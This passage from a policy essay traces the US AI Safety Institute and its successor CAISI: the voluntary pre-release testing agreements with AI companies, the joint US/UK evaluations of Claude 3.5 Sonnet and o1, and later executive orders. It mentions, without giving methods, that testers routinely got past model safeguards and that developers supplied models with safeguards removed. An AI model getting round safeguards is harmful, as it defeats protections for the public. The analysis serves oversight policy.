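They also had doubts about the tests. Developers disclosed too little about how they built their models, which would limit what outside testers could learn. Researchers had no consistent benchmarks, so evaluators might measure whether a model passed an arbitrary threshold. If the institute published only results, the public would not know how a model had achieved them or whether its developer had changed anything afterwards.

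One participant argued that safety is not a property of a model, because it depends on how the model interacts with people and its surroundings. The discussion of languages gave this argument some practical support. A model may misread a language that is poorly represented in its training, and someone could exploit the error to get around its safeguards. To find such a weakness, even a tester who cares only about security needs people who know the language and how its speakers use it. This is the groups' most convincing argument for sociotechnical evaluation, because such evaluation would improve the tests that Kelly already wanted to run.

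The critics were largely right about the institute's priorities, but less so about NIST's. The institute's own guidance was mainly about security, and the model tests it published in late 2024 measured biological, hacking and software skills. But most of this work concerned what people could do with AI in the near future, which is very different from studying human extinction.

### The consortium after Kelly left

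In early March 2025, a month after Kelly left, NIST sent consortium members a revised research agreement. In it, NIST instructed scientists working with the institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. The change followed a Trump policy against "ideological bias" in AI development.

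The civil-society groups had worried that safety would crowd out fairness. The terms "safety" and "fairness" were dropped at the same time, for a reason unrelated to how Kelly had divided the institute's attention.

NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026 and announced six task groups. One is called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, but its announced topics are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. It is meant to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence, so it is unlikely to satisfy people worried about bias in lending or arrests. NIST also restarted a group on chemical and biological security and expected the consortium's work to "resume in earnest in August 2026".

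The new terms restrict what members may say. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* gives them one approved statement about their participation and tells them to send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. In 2024 several members signed a public letter criticizing the institute's priorities. A member who wanted to sign a similar letter now would probably have to show NIST the text first.

### Later evidence on catastrophic risk

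The civil-society groups' example of a novel threat, AI that hijacks infrastructure, looks much less speculative than it did in March 2024. Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

Britain's AI Security Institute, the renamed counterpart of Kelly's office, tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on security puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The model could find and exploit flaws in vulnerable networks by itself, much faster than a person could. But the testers could not establish whether it would succeed against well-defended systems, as Quinn reported for the technology site Digit.

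Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, set out their case in a review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). The sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. The comparison makes Mythos look less exceptional, but it also means that more than one company had a model with these skills.

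Evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, Fox recalled that the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of AI risks, had discussed cyberattacks using AI as largely hypothetical. The 2026 edition covered real incidents, including partly autonomous attacks by state-level groups.

The Trump administration changed its position too. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that by May 2026 a new frontier model had prompted officials to reconsider. In June Trump set up a voluntary review of models before their release, covering what Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* describes as catastrophic cyber risk. Kelly had been planning something similar in July 2024.

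These findings justify her decision to test for hacking ability, but they don't show whether AI can help someone make a biological weapon, which needs its own evidence. They are even less informative about extinction, because a hacking test measures what a model can do when a tester gives it a target. Supporting Christiano's forecast of doom would also require evidence that AI systems are likely to turn against the people who run them, and that those people could not stop them.

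Many critics of such forecasts have not changed their minds. In May 2026, four weeks after the Mythos announcement, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna devoted a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, to a panel Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted on AI as an existential threat. They called the panel part of his "descent into doomerism". Someone can share their doubts about extinction and still want the government to test whether a new model can hack into a power station.

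## The charge that voluntary agreements could not bind companies

A government can test an unreleased model only if the developer hands it over. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to do that in August 2024, although Kelly's institute could not require it. Critics of this voluntary arrangement generally wanted the tests to happen, but objected that a company could ignore the results or stop taking part without breaking any rule.

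### What OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to

Each company signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute, which announced both on 29 August. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's "major new models" before and after their public release. The two sides would also research together how to measure and reduce the risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart, the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

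NIST did not publish the memoranda themselves, so outsiders did not know how long the testers would have or which models counted as major. Reich (2025), Kelly's former senior adviser, said in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk given two months after leaving the institute, that the memoranda contained detailed terms on how the institute would get access to the models and when it would share information about its tests.

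Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. In the same week, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have penalized developers for breaking its safety rules. OpenAI, Meta and Google had written to state lawmakers with their concerns. When the institute announced the agreements, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that it was "important that this happens at the national level", which Jackson took as a dig at the California bill. Companies facing penalties under state law had an obvious reason to prefer a nonbinding federal agreement. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

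### Haven's four tests

Three weeks after the agreements came out, *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) assessed them on transparency, expertise, accountability and implementation. Stephanie Haven, a technology policy fellow at Berkeley who had worked on elections and international conflicts at Meta, drew these criteria partly from the history of American transport and aviation, where enforceable safety standards had built public trust.

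She thought the agreements were a promising start on transparency, but what had happened in Britain made her cautious. OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers had made a similar pledge to UK AISI in 2023. By June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept it. OpenAI had shared models after launching them, but Haven could not establish whether it had given the British testers anything before a launch. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had told Politico that April that pre-release testing was a nice idea but "very difficult to implement".

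Haven considered NIST well placed to develop standards but doubted that it could compete for staff with companies that paid leading researchers nearly $1 million a year. Reich's appointment illustrates the difficulty, since Stanford lent him to the government and kept paying him. He later joked that one of his chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing. He said the whole team had about 20 to 25 people in the summer of 2024.

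Haven asked how companies could share models securely with several governments without exposing trade secrets, how they would fit the tests into their release schedules, and how much developers and testers would talk during the tests. More discussion would make the tests more thorough but take more of both sides' time.

She saw accountability as the main weakness. NIST had announced no way of enforcing the agreements and no consequence for a company that disregarded a bad result. It also had not defined which findings would require action. That omission matters as much as the lack of a penalty, because without an agreed threshold a company can decide that a worrying result is acceptable and still say it has kept its word.

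Haven nevertheless regarded the agreements as a foundation for something stronger. The Congressional Research Service noted in July 2026 that the 2024 agreements also did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

### The case for voluntary testing

Gregory Allen had raised a version of this problem with Kelly in the CSIS interview a month before the agreements. He asked why the government needed its own testers if companies already had an incentive to make safe products. Kelly replied that protecting national security and public safety was a core government function, and pointed again to the government specialists her institute could call on. She added that laboratories, research institutes and nonprofits were producing different standards, and that someone needed to set a "gold standard".

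Her point about expertise is stronger than her point about incentives. A company loses customers if its product fails them, but a model that helps a hacker may work well for the customer while harming someone else. Commercial incentives are therefore weakest for the risks the institute had chosen to test.

Kelly gave a different reason for caution at a Reuters conference in New York on 10 December 2024. *AI safety is hard to steer with science in flux* (Dastin, Li and Hu, 2024) reported her as saying that policymakers could hardly recommend safeguards "when we don't actually know which ones work and which ones don't". She said that people could easily get around the limits developers put on their models, and that the digital watermarks identifying AI-generated images were still too easy to tamper with.

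This is a good argument against a law that tells developers which safeguards to use, but a much weaker one against a law requiring them to submit models for testing, because the government can demand access to a model before anyone knows how to make it safe. Biden's order had already required some developers to report their own test results on that basis.

Reich said the companies cooperated partly because their executives knew that people could misuse their models. Government testing also let a company say that it was not the only judge of its own model, and might put it in a better legal position if something went wrong. The White House had negotiated the original promises of access with the companies in 2023, before the institute existed. Reich had not been in the room, but he believed the negotiation had not been difficult. As far as he knew, no company had left the arrangement by 17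 January 2025, his last day at the institute.

He also worried that, because the tests were so useful to the companies, people might mistake the institute for a safety certification agency, when it was testing for a narrow range of risks. He and his colleagues were "always at pains" to deny that they were certifying anything. His account makes the early cooperation plausible, but it also means that the arrangement depended on the companies continuing to find it useful.

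The best argument for starting with voluntary tests is that a later law would need the skills they build. Reich gave the example of a law requiring digital watermarks, which would do nothing until technical experts had agreed on what a watermark is and how to check for one. He thought the institute was there to inform policymakers, and that AI safety researchers should have draft regulations ready in case a catastrophe suddenly made Congress want them. Haven likewise thought the agreements would prepare the government for a time when testing was routine. Liu agrees that voluntary schemes build technical capacity among regulators, but warns that they do not become law unless someone plans for it.

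### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

While Kelly was director, the institute published two evaluations of models it had tested before their release, both done jointly with UK AISI. Anthropic released the first model, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 22 October 2024, and the results appeared four weeks later. OpenAI released the second, o1, on 5 December, and the results appeared on 18 December.

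NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the same areas except safeguards. The institutes ran separate tests and compared each model with similar models already available.

In some tests the model answered sets of questions. In others it worked as an agent, using software tools to complete a task in several steps. The testers' software described the task to the model, ran each command the model proposed inside an isolated virtual computer, and sent back the result, until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. In the American hacking test, o1 had to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. It had ten attempts at each of 40 challenges, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and a challenge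 counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Test (scores in per cent) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| Hacking at "apprentice" level (UK) | 36 | 29 | 36 | 46 |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57 | 48 | 48 | 49 |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66 | 64 | 50 | 67 |
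| General reasoning (UK) | 47 | 35 | 57 | 58 |

"Apprentice" tasks are those that UK AISI expects to require the skills of someone with one to three years' professional experience in cybersecurity. In the machine-learning test, 100 per cent is the greatest improvement that people had achieved.

On multiple-choice questions about practical biology research, both models did about as well as the comparison models. Sonnet scored well below human experts on most of them, but with specialized software it outscored the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The American testers got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases, and the British testers could do so routinely. NIST said this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems, and that a developer may have other protections against misuse.

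The o1 evaluation supports Kelly's claim about government expertise. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking tests, and others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. A private testing company would have trouble assembling that group.

The numbers are rough. o1's lead in the American hacking test came from four challenges, three of them in cryptography, and the margins of error were about eight percentage points either way. Sonnet scored 32.5 per cent on that test in the first evaluation and 35 per cent as a comparison model in the second. The version of o1 that the testers received had trouble using tools, so they had to adapt their software. It lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public version. US AISI and UK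 AISI (2024) also acknowledged in the technical report on o1 that only two of the British hacking tasks were at expert level and that none represented the skills of government hackers.

Both institutes gave the companies their findings before release, but there is no public evidence that either company changed or delayed its release because of them. In the technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) told readers not to take the results as an indication of whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release", and they repeated the warning for o1. The evaluations had no pass mark, so no model could fail them, and they left Haven's question about accountability unanswered. They do show that the institute could test models and would publish results unflattering to a company that had volunteered its model.

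### Did companies keep their promises?

Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that US and UK government testers examined several versions of a system that detects attempts to get around its safeguards. The testing took place before Anthropic released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the company says the findings helped it strengthen its defences. This is the company's own account and concerns the period after Kelly left, but it describes the kind of result she had hoped for, in which testers found weaknesses and the developer fixed them without being ordered to.

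A broader study was less encouraging. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they made to the Biden White House from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was only a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, with 11 companies scoring zero.

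These promises were different from those in the memoranda, and most of the 16 companies had no testing agreement with Kelly's institute. The scores also depended on what each company had disclosed. A zero for protecting model weights could mean that a company had poor security or that it had good security but had not disclosed it, so an outsider could not tell whether the company had kept its promise. Haven had the same difficulty with the unpublished memoranda.

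### New agreements and Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration kept the voluntary approach and extended it to more companies. On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then renamed CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

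By then the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure what a model can do without them. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings. This answers some of the doubts about expertise and implementation. Little had changed on accountability, and NIST still described the aim as "voluntary product improvements".

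Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a voluntary review with developers. A developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", which depends on how good the model is at hacking. If it qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using classified tests, and NIST has only a consulting role. Under the order, nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licence or any other requirement to get permission before releasing a model.

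Some officials had earlier compared the plan to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that a May draft had already ruled out mandatory approval and would have given the government up to 90 days with a model.

Liu records that some critics called the final order toothless. The Congressional Research Service said the review could miss dangerous models if a major developer declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if 30 days was too short. A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) said that developers cannot see the classified tests or check that the NSA applies them consistently, so they may decide that taking part is not worth the trouble. The memo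 proposed that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, carry out the assessments.

According to CBS News, the administration finished the detailed framework in August (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but had still not published it in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, described a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wanted it made public. Large companies had seen the rules in advance, while most open-source developers had not. Haven had made a similar complaint in 2024 about the secrecy of the agreements.

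### The order to Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the government showed that it could restrict a model without any agreement. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models off for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

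Anthropic called this an export controls directive. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined its legal basis. Anthropic told Cyber Daily that officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of one way around the model's safeguards. The company said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

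The restrictions lasted for weeks. Newsday reported that Anthropic then made Fable 5 widely available again but could offer Mythos 5 only to American organisations that the government had approved. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) argued that the administration was creating the licensing system that its executive order had disclaimed. That overstates the case a little, since the department intervened after a release and did not require every developer to get permission beforehand. But the arrangement for Mythos 5 was close to licensing, because the government had to approve its customers.

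The episode could also make voluntary testing harder. An unnamed lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* asked why a developer would cooperate if it thought the government's tests were inaccurate and could lead to such drastic action. This is a drawback of adding penalties to a voluntary scheme, because a company that fears the result can withhold its next model from the testers unless the law also requires it to hand the model over.

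*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let Britain's institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic had been one of the first companies to keep its promise to the British testers, and the decision caused concern within the British government. The refusal shows that even a cooperative developer can say no, as the critics had warned in 2024, though it does not show that Anthropic stopped working with the American office.

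In 2025 California imposed binding duties on large developers through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a narrower successor to SB 1047. The act requires them to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and lets the state seek fines. It does not require them to get the state's approval before releasing a model. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.
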